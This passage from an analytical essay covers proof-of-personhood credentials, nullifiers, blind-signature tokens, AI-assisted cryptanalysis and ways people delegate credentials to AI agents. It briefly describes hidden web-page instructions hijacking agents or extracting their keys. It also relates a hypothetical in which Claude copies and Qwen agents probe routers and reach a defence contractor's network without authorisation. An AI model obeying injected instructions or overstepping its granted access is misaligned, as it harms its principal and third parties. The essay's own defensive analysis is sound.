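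A single helper could work out who was behind any nullifier by trying every account, according to *Web2 Nullifiers using vOPRF*, a proposal on an Ethereum research forum that uses the same method for email addresses. Networks therefore split the secret so that a set number of helpers must cooperate. For 13 servers around the world and a user in Austria, TACEO calculated a delay of about 315 milliseconds if any seven servers must answer and about 515 if nine must. A phone needs roughly another second to prepare the first proof. According to TACEO's *Distributed Nullifiers*, World and the passport-based system zkPassport already use the service in production.

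If enough helpers collude, they can find out which account is behind each code. They still can't get anyone past the limit by issuing a second code for the same action, because the account's position and the helpers' secret determine the code. Replacing the secret is the exception. IPTF notes that this changes the codes, so a service that compares new codes with old ones will not recognise anyone. TACEO's design lets the helpers redistribute the pieces of a secret among new servers without changing the secret.

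A service can use World ID to limit each person to three posts a day by requesting proofs for actions named, say, "post 1, 5 December" to "post 3, 5 December". The limit would fail if the service used session proofs, which World ID offers for recognising returning users. Session proofs contain a random action, so their codes never repeat, and a developer who checked them for duplicates would never catch someone posting more than three times.

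Recovery is easy as long as the user still has one working key. Someone who has lost all their keys needs outside help, and Coinlive reports that version 4.0 has an optional recovery agent for this. An agent that can restore the owner's access could presumably also take over the account. Without an agent, World would still have to either lock the person out or let them open a second account.

### Tokens that the issuer counts

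In Privacy Pass, a family of internet standards, the issuer sets the limit by giving each person a fixed number of tokens per period. Each use uses up one token. A new batch replaces the old one at the end of the period, so no secret has to last longer than that.

The tokens have to be anonymous, or the issuer could record who received each one. Browsers do this with blind signatures, which David Chaum invented in the 1980s. For example, an issuer might have a public key consisting of the number 33 and the exponent 3, and a private exponent of 7. All results are remainders after division by 33.

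1. The browser wants a signature on a random token, 5. It picks another random number, 2, and sends 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7.
2. The issuer signs by raising 7 to the power of 7, which leaves 28.
3. The browser divides 28 by 2 and gets 14, the signature on 5.

Any website can check the token by confirming that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 33. The issuer has seen 7 and 28 but never 5 or 14, so it can't recognise the token when a website later presents it. Real keys have more than 600 digits.

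The core Privacy Pass standards date from June 2024, and Cloudflare and Apple use them to let some visitors skip CAPTCHAs. These issuers vouch for a solved puzzle or a genuine device but not for a person, as Porcelli points out, so someone with ten phones gets ten allowances.

A newer variant, Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), would replace the batch with one credential that the holder can show a limited number of times, much like the k-use scheme above. ARC is not a standard. Its two Internet Engineering Task Force drafts were last revised on 2 March 2026 and expired on 3 September, because drafts there lapse after about six months without a new version. A new version could still revive them.

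Mozilla and Cloudflare are backing a related project, PACT, which they announced in June 2026. It would give browsers anonymous credentials based on something scarce, such as a paid subscription or a phone number. Porcelli objects that these cost an attacker no more than they cost an ordinary user. The PACT nullifier also depends on the credential and the period but not on the website, so someone who visits two sites in one period would show both the same code, and the sites could match it.

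### The Clear Human Web

Porcelli's own design combines Privacy Pass tokens with European identity documents. EU law requires every member state to offer residents a free digital wallet by the end of 2026. The wallet holds a signed identity record, and each state must make sure the record is unique to one person. This would solve the enrolment problem, at least for people who live in the EU and own a suitable phone.

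Porcelli puts one registered issuer between the wallet and the websites. Without it, each website would have to register with the authorities before asking the wallet for the record, and two websites shown the same record could tell that they had the same visitor.

1. Once per period, the wallet shows the issuer the signed record without the name or other details, along with a pseudonym that it generates for that issuer.
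2. The issuer checks the record and signs k blinded tokens. It stores only the pseudonym and how many times it has supplied it.
3. When the person visits a participating website, the browser spends one token. The site checks it against a public list of issuers' keys and rejects any token it has seen before.
4. The person can then read freely for the length of the session, up to a speed that the site sets.

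Website publishers need a similar proof so that visitors can tell a person is responsible for the site, even if an AI model wrote the pages.

A participating site learns only which issuer vouched for a visitor. Even if the site pools its records with the issuer's, the token does not reveal who visited. The timing might reveal this if the person collected tokens a few seconds before the visit, so browsers collect them in advance. A visitor's network address can also identify them unless they use Tor, a network that hides it. A state that runs the issuer learns who has tokens but not what they read.

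Porcelli derives a limit on how many separate visitors one person can appear as on one site in one period. The limit is the sum of the k values of the issuers that the site accepts. If a site accepts one issuer that gives out 50 tokens and another that gives out 30, nobody should be able to appear as more than 80 visitors.

This holds only if the issuers are honest and each person has one pseudonym per issuer. Today's wallets do not enforce the second condition, because the current specification requires them to let users hold several pseudonyms at the same issuer and delete them at will. Someone could get 5,000 tokens from an issuer that allows 50 per pseudonym by showing their record under 100 pseudonyms, and software could presumably automate much of that. Porcelli acknowledges that the Clear Human Web currently limits tokens per pseudonym, not per person.

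The issuer could get around this by recognising the identity record itself when someone presents it again. But this works only because of a privacy weakness, which the wallets' designers want to remove by giving each wallet a batch of single-use copies. The proper solution is a wallet that can generate only one pseudonym per person at each issuer. The European Commission's technical framework lists this as a requirement, but the current design does not support it.

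A smaller problem is that a dishonest site could take a visitor's token and use it at another site, because the stored tokens work once at each participating site. This would use up part of that person's allowance and perhaps let in a bot. The browser can instead ask for a token tied to one site, but then the issuer learns when the visit happens.

Porcelli would eventually like a version that needs no issuer. The wallet would prove that it holds a valid record and compute one pseudonym from the record, the site and the period, using the formula at the start of this section with k set to one. A site could then refuse an abusive visitor for the rest of the period, which it can't do with tokens. Current software makes such proofs in under a second on a phone, but it always reveals at least one detail from the record and can't yet produce the pseudonym. Porcelli offers a design and an analysis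 of it, but no working system or measurements of the resources it would need.

### Could AI forge the proofs?

The limit on uses depends heavily on the claim by Adler and colleagues that AI can't get past state-of-the-art cryptography. Someone who could forge a proof would face no limit, and the forgery would be hard to notice because an anonymous code from a fake member looks like any other. A service might become suspicious only when it had received more codes in a period than everyone enrolled could produce.

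In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that one researcher, working with its Claude Mythos Preview model, had found an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that could withstand quantum computers. HAWK had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing, and effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys. Each bit of key strength doubles the work an attack requires, so halving 128 bits to 64 makes an attack about 18 billion billion times easier. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

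PostQuantum.com reported the other result in September, in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. RSA-896 and RSA-260 are large numbers that the company RSA published decades ago as a challenge. RSA signatures are secure only while nobody can split the public number into its prime factors. In the example above, anyone who sees that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the private exponent and sign as many tokens as they like.

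No credential scheme described here uses HAWK. Several use RSA, but with longer keys.

| System | What an attacker would have to break | What factoring 2,048-bit numbers would allow |
|---|---|---|
| World ID 4.0 | Elliptic curves or a hash function | Nothing |
| ARC | An elliptic curve | Nothing |
| Privacy Pass tokens that any website can check | RSA with 2,048-bit keys | Unlimited tokens |
| Clear Human Web | The same RSA tokens, or the signatures on EU identity records | Unlimited tokens |
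| Enrolment by passport chip | RSA or elliptic curves, depending on the country | False passports from countries that use such keys |

Factoring a 2,048-bit number takes tens of billions of times as much work as factoring an 896-bit one, by the usual formula for the number field sieve, the best published general method for ordinary computers. The September result therefore does not threaten the tokens by itself. A better algorithm would change that estimate, and an AI system did find a weakness in HAWK that experts had missed. But HAWK was a new scheme, and mathematicians have been attacking RSA since the 1970s.

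If someone factored an issuer's key, they could make tokens but couldn't tell who had visited which site. The random number that the browser mixes in hides the token completely, however much computing power an attacker has.

World ID's proofs use an elliptic curve called BN254, which cryptographers originally estimated to provide 128 bits of security. Estimates fell to around 100 bits after Taechan Kim and Razvan Barbulescu published a better attack in 2016, developed without help from AI. Breaking the curve is still far out of reach, but there is now less margin against further improvements in attacks.

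An attacker is more likely to get in through a mistake in the software. A zero-knowledge proof shows that certain equations hold, and if a programmer leaves one out, a false statement can pass. Least Authority's *OPRF Circom Circuits Security Audit Report* (2026) lists six faults in the code for TACEO's helper system, including a missing equation. In another, a multiplication started from the number 8 instead of one of the inputs, so about half the results would have been wrong and the proofs would still have passed. Three of the six, including the multiplication fault, were in a part that the live system did not use, and TACEO fixed them all. The auditors did not examine the software that checks the finished proofs, and that software has to make several further checks itself. An AI system that can find a flaw in a signature scheme can also look for a missing equation, as can the people defending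 the system.

A large quantum computer would break both RSA and the elliptic curves, so all these systems will eventually need different cryptography. HAWK's withdrawal leaves one fewer candidate for replacing the signatures, and IPTF describes quantum-resistant versions of the helper protocol as still in research. The switch also creates the same problem as a lost phone, because a new function F gives everyone new codes. Unless a service can connect these to the old ones, every member gets a fresh allowance and every banned member can come back once.

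## How a person can pass a credential to an AI agent

An agent can't enrol for a personhood credential, so it has to rely on a person's. Premise 3 requires every acting agent to show a credential that a service can trace to the agent's principal. How well the service can trace it depends on how the person passes the credential on.

Suppose Ana wants an agent to buy her a flight to Lisbon. In a handover, she would open an account with the airline herself and give the agent the password. She could instead give the agent its own cryptographic key and use her credential once to register that key. Or she could sign a mandate, which states what the agent may do, for what purpose and until when. The agent would then show the mandate to the airline.

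| Form of delegation | What the airline sees | What it can limit per person | How Ana stops the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handover | Ana's account | Accounts and purchases | Changes the password |
| Registered key | The agent's key and an anonymous number for the person behind it | Purchases | Removes the key, if the register allows it |
| Signed mandate | The agent, its permissions, and Ana's identity or a pseudonym | Purchases, if Ana's login is limited to one per person | Cancels the mandate or lets it expire |

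### Being a person and having permission

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) lists what a third party should be able to verify about an agent: that it is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific human, and that it has the permissions it needs. Proof of personhood helps verify only the human. If Ana's agent picks a €2,000 business-class seat, the airline may know that a real person is behind the purchase without knowing whether she agreed to the price.

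Ana could type her card number into the agent's instructions and tell it to spend no more than €300. South and colleagues advise against this because the limit depends on the agent behaving as expected, which hidden instructions on a web page might prevent. They recommend that the booking site store the card and enforce the limit.

Handing over an account can also harm honest users. South and colleagues give the example of a physician whose agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the physician's own credentials. The portal gives it the full patient record, including a video assessment. The agent can only read text, so it makes a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the physician overlooks. If the login had identified the user as a text-only agent, the portal could have prompted a human to watch the video.

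### A registered key: World's AgentKit

World released a beta of AgentKit, its toolkit for registering agents' keys, in March 2026. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* describes it as an extension of World ID that works with x402, a protocol from Coinbase and Cloudflare that lets software pay for individual web requests. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a World Foundation engineer explains that AgentKit is combined with x402 because agents that can pay for themselves can buy up scarce things such as tickets, and charging them does not stop a buyer with enough money.

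The agent needs a wallet, which here means a pair of keys. It signs messages with the private key, and other people recognise it by an address derived from the public key. Two documents together cover the whole process. *World AgentKit* is a set of instructions from Exa, a search company that accepts these proofs, and *Human-Verified Agent Email* (Pico, 2026) is a blog post by a developer of the email service AgentLair.

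1. Ana types a command containing the wallet's address, scans a QR code with World's app and approves the link. She must already have been to an Orb.
2. The software records the wallet in AgentBook, a public register that runs as a program on a blockchain.
3. When the agent asks Exa for a search, Exa replies with a challenge, a short message containing its own web address, the time and a random number.
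4. The agent signs the challenge with the wallet's private key and sends it back.
5. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook. The lookup returns an anonymous identifier for the person, called a humanId.
6. Exa checks how much that person has already used and decides whether to serve the request, for example under a free monthly quota.

Ana needs her phone only for the first step. After that, the agent can prove that a person backs it even while she is asleep. But the proof shows only that she once decided to back the agent, perhaps months ago, not that she approved the current request.

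AgentBook lists wallets, not individual agents. Browserbase's *Human verification with AgentKit*, from a company that rents out browsers to agents, notes that any agent with the wallet's private key can prove human backing. Ana could give a thousand agents the same key, and AgentBook would still show one wallet. Exa could limit their total searches but couldn't tell how many agents were making them.

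Premise 3 is that agents *must* show a credential, but neither company requires one. Registering with AgentKit gets an agent a discount or a better browser. An unregistered agent can still pay Exa for its searches. At Browserbase it gets a standard browser, while a registered agent gets a "Verified" browser that bot-protection companies recognise. Customers with an ordinary Browserbase account can get the Verified browser through their plan, without proof of personhood.

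In Browserbase's version, the websites that the agent visits see only the Verified browser, not the wallet or the World ID. That is good for Ana's privacy, but it means a ticket site could not use the proof to limit her to two tickets. According to Browserbase's *AgentKit quickstart*, the company checks the proof only when a session begins.

### The same identifier everywhere

A forum and a shop that use nullifiers receive two unrelated codes for the same person. In the code that Pico published for AgentBook, the lookup takes the wallet's address and the name of a blockchain, but nothing that depends on the service, so any two services that look up the same wallet in the same register get the same humanId.

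Ana can't avoid this by using a different wallet for each service. Exa keeps one counter for all of a person's agents, so her wallets must all lead to the same humanId there. AgentBook gives every company the same answer, so the wallets lead to that humanId at other services too. The nullifier formula uses AgentBook as the service, so every company that consults AgentBook gets the same code for Ana.

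A possible exception is that AgentLair and Exa might see different identifiers for the same person. AgentLair's code used a copy of AgentBook on a blockchain called Base, whereas Exa uses one on World Chain.

The humanId poses a serious privacy risk. If Exa and AgentLair compared records, they could see that the same person searched for divorce lawyers on Monday and emailed a landlord on Tuesday. They would not learn Ana's name from AgentBook, but they might from a payment. Browserbase mentions that, for convenience, the same wallet can both pay for sessions and prove personhood. Payments on Base are public, and the exchange that sold Ana her digital dollars probably checked her passport. Anyone who connects one of her wallets to her name can use the humanId to find the rest, including wallets she registers later.

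A single request from an agent doesn't reveal who the human is, which Browserbase's *AgentKit by Tools for Humanity* lists as a privacy benefit. But AgentBook doesn't meet Adler and colleagues' requirement that services be unable to match users even when they pool their records. A World ID may therefore meet their definition of a personhood credential when Ana uses it from her phone, but not when her agent uses it through AgentBook.

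A shared identifier is useful to anyone who wants to limit agents. Two ticket sites could enforce one limit between them, and a researcher could count how many wallets each person has registered. Unlinkable codes prevent both. AgentKit's design allows counting but gives up unlinkability, whether or not its designers intended that trade-off.

### What changed after the beta

World ID 4.0 came a month after AgentKit and added single-use codes, which Mobile ID World describes as a way to stop websites from correlating visits. The codes protect Ana when her phone makes the proof. An agent that uses AgentBook points to an old registration instead of making a new World ID proof, so it does not automatically get this protection.

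AgentKit 1.0 was supposed to follow the 4.0 release. The engineer in DefiLlama's interview expected it to benefit from replaceable keys, account recovery and apps built by other companies, but did not mention a separate identifier for each service. He also expected later versions to accept passports as well as Orb scans. AgentBook would then need to recognise when a passport and an Orb scan belong to the same person, or it would give some people two identifiers.

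In June, World made AgentKit easier to use. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that people could connect their World ID through an interface called ToolRouter, generate an access key and give it to an agent such as Claude Code or Codex. World demonstrated this by selling hats, limited to one per person. In October it offered banks a package of AgentKit, its identity app and its Zoom check, according to FinWave Japan's *World、金融機関向けAIセキュリティ「World ID for banking and finance」を発表* (2026). None of these announcements describes a per-service identifier for agents, and the instructions from Exa and Browserbase rely on the AgentBook lookup, so the lack of such an identifier still appears to be a problem.

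This problem looks fixable. Ana's phone could compute her nullifier for the airline and sign a statement tying it to a key that the agent uses only there. The agent would need a different key for each service, since a shared key would link them again. Ana would also have to prepare these statements in advance or approve a new one whenever the agent reached an unfamiliar website, an interruption that AgentBook avoids.

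*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes that agents on the Ethereum blockchain make zero-knowledge proofs themselves. An agent could prove, for example, that its reputation score is above some threshold, and nullifiers would prevent double use. But to make such proofs by itself, an agent must have access to a secret, and anyone who copies the secret can make them too.

### A signed mandate

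South and colleagues build their mandate from two standards that most large websites already use. OpenID Connect supports buttons such as "Sign in with Google", and OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one app limited access to an account in another. Their design has three tokens, which are short signed files.

- A user token comes from the company that runs Ana's login and identifies her account.
- An agent token identifies the agent and can describe its abilities and limitations.
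- A delegation token, signed by Ana, refers to the other two and sets out the agent's permissions and how long they last.

For the Lisbon flight, the delegation token might allow one purchase from this airline, for at most €300, before midnight on Friday. The airline checks the signatures, the date and the price. It also checks that the token refers to this agent, so another agent can't use Ana's permission unless it has also stolen this agent's key.

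People don't usually write permissions as rules, so South and colleagues propose translating ordinary instructions into settings that a service can enforce and others can audit. This works better for precise instructions. An airline can enforce "under €300", but it can't check "nothing too early" unless somebody decides what counts as early.

A mandate traces an agent to a login, which may not correspond to a distinct person. South and colleagues would accept an email account, a company account or a stronger digital identity, so someone with fifty email addresses could use each one to sign a valid mandate for a different agent. South and colleagues suggest adding a personhood credential where this matters, and premise 3 requires it.

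Privacy also depends on the login. An email address is less private than a humanId because it often contains the person's name. OpenID Connect lets the login company give each website a different pseudonym for Ana. The websites can't match these pseudonyms by themselves, but the login company knows all of them. This is weaker than the unlinkability Adler and colleagues ask for.

The Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), an industry group, is working on a related standard. In September 2025, it announced a Trusted AI Agents Working Group to specify privacy-preserving technologies that work across different companies' agents (DIF, 2025). The foundation usually has people hold their own identifiers and credentials, so that no login company needs to take part each time someone uses them. This could suit personhood credentials better than South and colleagues' design. However, websites already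 run most of the software for that design, which is a practical advantage because a scheme can't limit anything until websites adopt it.

### When agents start other agents

Ana's agent might start one agent to compare fares, another to find a hotel and a third to read reviews. If Ana has handed over her login, all of them can use it. With AgentKit, they can share the wallet's key, or she can use her phone to register a new wallet for each.

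Mandates can form a chain. Ana signs one for her agent, her agent signs a narrower one for each sub-agent, and the airline follows the signatures back to Ana. No sub-agent should have more authority than the agent that started it.

That rule doesn't limit total spending. If Ana allows her agent €300 and it allows three sub-agents €200 each, every mandate is narrower than the one above it, but together the sub-agents can spend €600. Somebody has to keep a running total for Ana. The airline can do this if all the purchases are from the airline, but if they are spread over several companies, whoever handles the payments would have to do it.

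Personhood works the same way. However many agents are in the chain, it ends with one person, so a forum can apply her limit of three posts a day to all of them together. This is an important strength of delegation, because starting sub-agents doesn't make her count as more than one person.

OAuth's 2020 standard for exchanging tokens can record a chain of agents. Services that follow it decide whether to accept a request based on the person and the agent making the request, and the earlier agents in the chain don't affect the decision. These services won't refuse a request because an earlier agent was hijacked, so the company issuing the tokens has to stop issuing them for that chain.

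It is harder to say where the chain should end when agents have different owners. Ana's agent might hire a translation agent run by a company. If that agent posts on the forum, the post could count against Ana's limit or that of someone at the company. South and colleagues describe agents for a hospital and an insurer that check each other's authority before settling a claim, where both principals are organisations. A per-person limit needs a further rule to decide which person, if any, such agents count against.

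### Stolen keys and cancelled permissions

Storing secrets in an agent is risky because agents read web pages and emails written by strangers. An attacker can hide instructions in a page for the agent to reveal its key. If a separate program holds the key and signs on the agent's behalf, the attacker can't copy the key, but a hijacked agent can still get signatures from that program.

AgentKit's signed messages expire quickly. Browserbase's sample code gives them five minutes, and Pico's also records each message's random number so that nobody can use the message twice. These measures stop someone who intercepts a message, but not someone who has the private key and can sign new ones.

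Everything the thief does counts against Ana's allowance, so the thief is limited to that allowance and Ana loses whatever they use. If they send spam and AgentLair bans her humanId, the ban also covers her other wallets, and other services could copy it because they see the same identifier. She can't get a new humanId by registering another wallet. Replacing the keys on her phone wouldn't help either, because the agent uses a different key.

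A person whose wallet is stolen would want to remove it from AgentBook. Exa, Pico and Browserbase all explain how to register a wallet but not how to remove one, and Browserbase warns that ending a session does not remove the registration. All three also describe registration as a one-time step. Adler and colleagues want credentials to expire or require fresh checks, and a permanent registration gets around that requirement. Unless World removes old entries, an agent could keep proving that a human backs it after that person has died.

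Mandates handle this better because they can expire. If each one lasts an hour, a thief can use a stolen mandate for at most an hour, but an agent that works eight hours overnight needs seven renewals. Ana's phone could issue them automatically, but it would also keep renewing a hijacked agent's mandate until she noticed.

Alternatively, the airline can ask the login company whether Ana has cancelled the mandate. Cancellations then take effect quickly, but the login company learns where her agent is shopping. The login company could instead publish a list of cancelled mandates for every service to download. This protects her privacy, but the thief can keep using the mandate until the next download. Services also have to check every mandate in a chain, or a sub-agent could keep acting after Ana had cancelled its parent agent's mandate.

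### Would honest people disclose their agents?

One problem Adler and colleagues want to solve is agents that misrepresent whose goals they serve. A delegated credential would let an agent show that it acts for a real person without naming them, and a service could hold that person responsible by refusing their other agents. Adler and colleagues suggest that agents need something comparable to HTTPS, which lets a browser check that it has reached the right website.

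They also expect disclosure to become the norm. Trustworthy principals have a reason to show that a person is behind their agents, so a service can become suspicious of agents that don't show this. Suppose 1,000 agents visit a shop and 100 of them are malicious. If none has a credential, each has a 10% chance of being malicious. If the principals behind 800 of the 900 honest agents attach credentials, only 200 agents remain without one, and half of those are malicious. The shop can reasonably treat those 200 with suspicion, which gives the principals behind the last 100 honest agents a strong reason to disclose as well.

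HTTPS followed a similar path. Once most websites had it, Google's Chrome browser began to label the others "Not secure", and few legitimate businesses wanted that label. Fraudsters then got HTTPS for their websites too, because it was free. A personhood credential should be harder for them to abuse, since they can't get a new one for every scam.

The argument works only if most honest people have a credential, and they don't yet. The 18 million people who have been to an Orb are about 0.2% of the world's population. If the same share of the shop's 900 honest principals had a World ID, two of them could disclose it, and the chance that an agent without a credential was bad would rise from 10% to 10.02%. People who use agents are probably more likely than average to have one. But even if 10% of the honest principals had one, the chance would rise only to 11%, and a shop that turned away everyone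 without a credential would mostly turn away honest customers.

Honest people also need to get better treatment when they disclose their agents. According to EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* (2026), World argued in October that websites may block agents that can't show a person is behind them. World gave the example of Amazon, which blocked an agent called Muse shortly after Muse launched, as a reason to attach proof of personhood. But Amazon might not want any agents in its shop, even those with a person behind them. In that case, a customer would be blocked if her agent announced itself but not if it quietly used her normal account.

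The most serious difficulty, which Adler and colleagues concede, is that a service may be unable to detect that someone has passed a credential to an agent without saying so. The argument about disclosure compares agents that have a credential with agents that don't. But a dishonest principal can do better by signing up as a person, with a genuine credential, and then letting the agent take over. The service would then count the agent among its human users and have no reason to suspect it.

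A service could ask for a new proof from time to time. Each proof shows that the holder, or someone with their phone, was available to approve the request, but not who does the work between proofs. If an approval takes ten seconds, a holder could give 360 an hour to agents working in their name on different websites. Requiring a face scan each time would make it harder to lend out the phone, but the holder could still scan their face and then let the agent continue.

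A service that wants a limit therefore has to ask everyone for a credential, because asking only agents gives people a reason to pass their agents off as human. Each account then traces to a person. Ana's forum can hold her to three posts a day whether she writes them herself or has fifty agents competing to draft them, but it can't find out how many agents she is using.

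## What a per-person limit counts: accounts, agents or actions

The conclusion of the five-premise argument is about how many agents one person can run, which goes beyond a limit on posts. Whether it follows depends partly on what counts as one agent, and people who build and study agents count them in several ways.

### What counts as one agent

Reid and colleagues define agents by a loop in which the model plans a step, the software around it carries out the step, and the model reads the result before planning the next. They don't count a program that answers one question and stops as an agent, because it has no such loop.

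*Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) describes a design for a shared knowledge base in which an agent's permanent identifier is its API key, which works like a password for programs. A thousand loops that share a key would count as one agent, and one loop with two keys would count as two. *Toward Web 4.0* defines a blockchain agent as an identifier with a set of keys, a list of capabilities, an AI model and a level of autonomy, so a single agent can have several keys.

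*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that counting models, running copies or conversations is not a reliable way to count agents. In its imagined example from 2030, someone lets Claude speed up their home internet connection. Claude starts seventeen copies of itself, some of which consult a service built on GPT-7, while a cluster of small Qwen agents probes nearby routers. Three months later the FBI calls about unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network, and the Qwen agents no longer exist. The original Claude and its copies could count as one agent, since they began as identical copies, or as eighteen, since each has its own task and memory.

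Real teams of agents are already larger than that. In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) says one researcher and dozens of agents did the work in 11 days. Anthropic's technical report says a small team started the project, and that people occasionally commented on priorities but left the mathematics to Claude.

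In a follow-up that Martin reports, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours with nobody steering them. One agent led and 999 helped. Each had its own virtual machine, but all their requests to the model passed through one gateway, so the team counts as 1,000 by machine and as one by gateway.

| What one counts | Number in the follow-up |
|---|---|
| AI models | 1 |
| Running loops | 1,000 |
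| API keys for the model | Possibly 1, if the gateway used the same key for every agent |
| Accounts at outside services | 0, because the agents had no internet access |

Defining an agent as a running loop fits the argument best, because people who worry about someone running a thousand agents usually have running loops in mind. One agent is then one loop with its own working memory, for as long as the loop runs. A sub-agent counts as another agent if it has its own loop.

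A limit on how many agents a person can run at once can have a very different effect from the same limit per day. Suppose a person's agent starts ten sub-agents an hour and each runs for six minutes. On average one sub-agent is running at any moment, but 240 run over a day. A limit of five at a time would rarely affect this person, while a limit of five a day would stop them within the first hour.

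The number of loops is also a poor measure of how much work they do. The September agents produced roughly 6 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and the follow-up team produced a third as many. If "dozens" means about 50, that is around 120 million tokens per agent in September and 2 million in the follow-up. A limit on loops would have counted the follow-up team as twenty times as big, even though it produced less text. That team wasn't necessarily more efficient, since it had a newer model and started with 47 results from the first proof.

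If the earlier example limit of twenty agents had applied to every loop, it would have ruled out both Fermat projects, even though neither misrepresented how many people were taking part. Premise 3 avoids some of this harm because it covers only agents that act outside their own computer, which the 1,000 agents could not do. If they had needed to look things up on websites, the limit would have applied to them.

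Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an AI's actions to a human, from "thick" identity, which tells one AI agent from another. They want both, because an agent may pursue goals its owner never chose, and the law can then deter the agent only if courts can tell which one to punish. Personhood credentials can supply only thin identity, so they make it possible to count the total actions of a person's agents but not the number of agents.

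### The most accounts one person can open

Suppose that all five premises hold and that a forum accepts credentials from several issuers. Ana has c of these credentials, one from each issuer she qualifies with, and the forum allows k accounts per credential. Nullifiers with a counter from 1 to k enforce this, so her own credentials can open at most k × c accounts. If she also controls r credentials obtained from other people, each of those can open another k, so

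accounts ≤ k(c + r).

If Ana has three credentials of her own and none from anyone else, and each credential allows two accounts, she can have at most 2 × (3 + 0) = 6 accounts.

This result depends on all five premises. Premise 1 limits c, and premise 2 lets the forum enforce k. Under premise 3, an agent can't open an account without a credential. Premise 4 makes r zero. Premise 5 is needed because a careless issuer could give Ana extra credentials and a careless forum could ignore repeated codes. If replacing a lost phone gives a person a new secret and new codes, each replacement must also count as a credential in c.

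Limiting a person to six accounts is much better than letting them have fifty. Suppose a kettle has 40 honest reviews that average three stars. Fifty fake five-star reviews would raise the average to 4.1, but six would raise it to only 3.3. A shop that wanted a stricter limit could allow one account per credential, or accept only one issuer and turn away customers who don't qualify with that issuer.

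The forum can't tell that the six accounts belong to the same person, because their codes look unrelated. If the forum bans one account for abuse, Ana can keep using the other five. But she can't replace the banned one, because the code that opened it stays on the forum's list.

The formula contains no term for agents. One agent could log in to each of Ana's six accounts in turn, or each account could have a thousand agents of its own. All 6,000 agents would satisfy premise 3, since each acts through an account that traces to her.

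In this argument, only the job that premise 5 gives to agent hosts limits how many agents Ana can run. Without it, the first four premises and honest issuers and services still limit her accounts and let services limit her actions, but she can run as many agents as she can afford.

Computing power somewhat limits how many agents one person can run. Martin reports that when all the agents shared one machine, it reached its limits at about 100 agents, and more than half of the 100-agent runs had to stop or restart. The team solved this by giving each agent its own virtual machine. Someone with enough money can do the same, so the limit isn't fixed.

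The formula also covers only one service at a time. If 1,000 forums all use the same rule, Ana can have six accounts at each and 6,000 altogether without breaking any forum's rules, and unlinkable credentials prevent the forums from noticing. Her accounts elsewhere don't affect a product rating or a vote at one site, but they matter a great deal in a campaign to spread a rumour across the web.

The limit doesn't apply to services that don't ask for a credential. A seller who can post only six reviews in the shop can still post many more on a review site that lets anyone register, or have agents email customers. Each service that starts checking credentials protects its own ratings and votes, but it may push some of the abuse to services that don't check.

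### Quotas shared by all of a person's agents

A per-person quota is an allowance of actions or goods that all of one person's agents share. If a service allows Q actions per credential in some period, then

actions ≤ Q(c + r).

Neither the number of accounts nor the number of agents appears in this formula, so the forum doesn't need a definition of an agent.

How much Ana can post depends on whether the quota applies to accounts or credentials. If she has three credentials and two accounts for each, a daily limit of three posts per account lets her post 18 times a day. A limit of three per credential lets her post nine times. Limiting her to three requires either a single issuer or a way to recognise that credentials from different issuers belong to the same person, which would weaken her privacy.

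Exa, the search company that accepts proofs from World's AgentKit, runs a quota of this kind. Each verified human gets 100 free searches and 100 free requests for page contents per calendar month, or 200 free requests in total, shared by all of that person's agents. World ID is the only credential that counts, so c is one.

Without the shared count, someone could register 1,000 wallets and get 200,000 free requests a month. With it, if 1,000 agents each tried one search, 100 searches would be free and Exa would ask the other 900 agents to pay.

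Those 900 can pay, and a customer who uses an ordinary Exa API key skips both the free quota and the payment request. The quota therefore limits only how much one person can search for free. That is a sensible aim for a free trial, but a quota like this would not stop a person's agents from flooding a service with requests. It would only make the flood more expensive.

World's sale of "Human in the Loop" hats is a better example of a limit on the item being claimed. According to Unchained, World offered 500 hats, one to each holder of a World ID, so setting up extra agents did not entitle anyone to extra hats. Agents found the shop through Exa, applied a discount code and completed the order. Buyers in the United States, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom claimed all 500.

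One of the buyers, bykamo, describes in *I Bought a $100 Hat for $0* registering an agent's wallet, having the agent request a discount code, and receiving a $100 hat in Kyoto without paying anything, even for shipping. The last eight characters of the code matched the last eight of the nullifier from the registration, so bykamo infers that the shop's software derives the code from the nullifier. If so, another agent with the same owner would get the same code.

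bykamo suggests that cryptography would then enforce the limit without a database entry. That is only partly right. A repeated code is useful only if the shop remembers that someone has already used it, just as the forum has to store the codes for its posts. The checkout link also includes a quantity, so the shop has to make sure that the discount covers only one hat.

Extra agents can still help their owner in ways a quota doesn't limit. Fifty agents could watch the shop and order the moment the sale opened, which would improve Ana's chance of getting a hat before they ran out, though not of getting two. On the forum, she could choose her three posts from fifty drafts. If the worry is that AI-written posts are too persuasive, a limit of three a day reduces how many of them people see but doesn't make each one less persuasive.

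### Why limits on each agent do not add up

A service could instead give each agent its own limit, which looks simpler because the agent makes the request, but a person could then get a higher total by starting more agents. If the forum allows three posts per agent, Ana can make 150 posts by starting fifty agents. Permissions that a person gives their own agents have the same weakness. Ana's sub-agents could spend €600 between them, although she had allowed only €300.

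*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives a similar example, in which an agent permitted to buy one item lets two purchasing agents buy one each. In general, n agents that may each buy m items can buy n × m in total. If each of ten agents passes its full permission to ten more, those 100 new agents can together buy 100 times the limit for one agent.

Their solution is a shared record of how much of the total remains. Each agent has to reserve part of it before buying.

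1. The record shows that one item remains.
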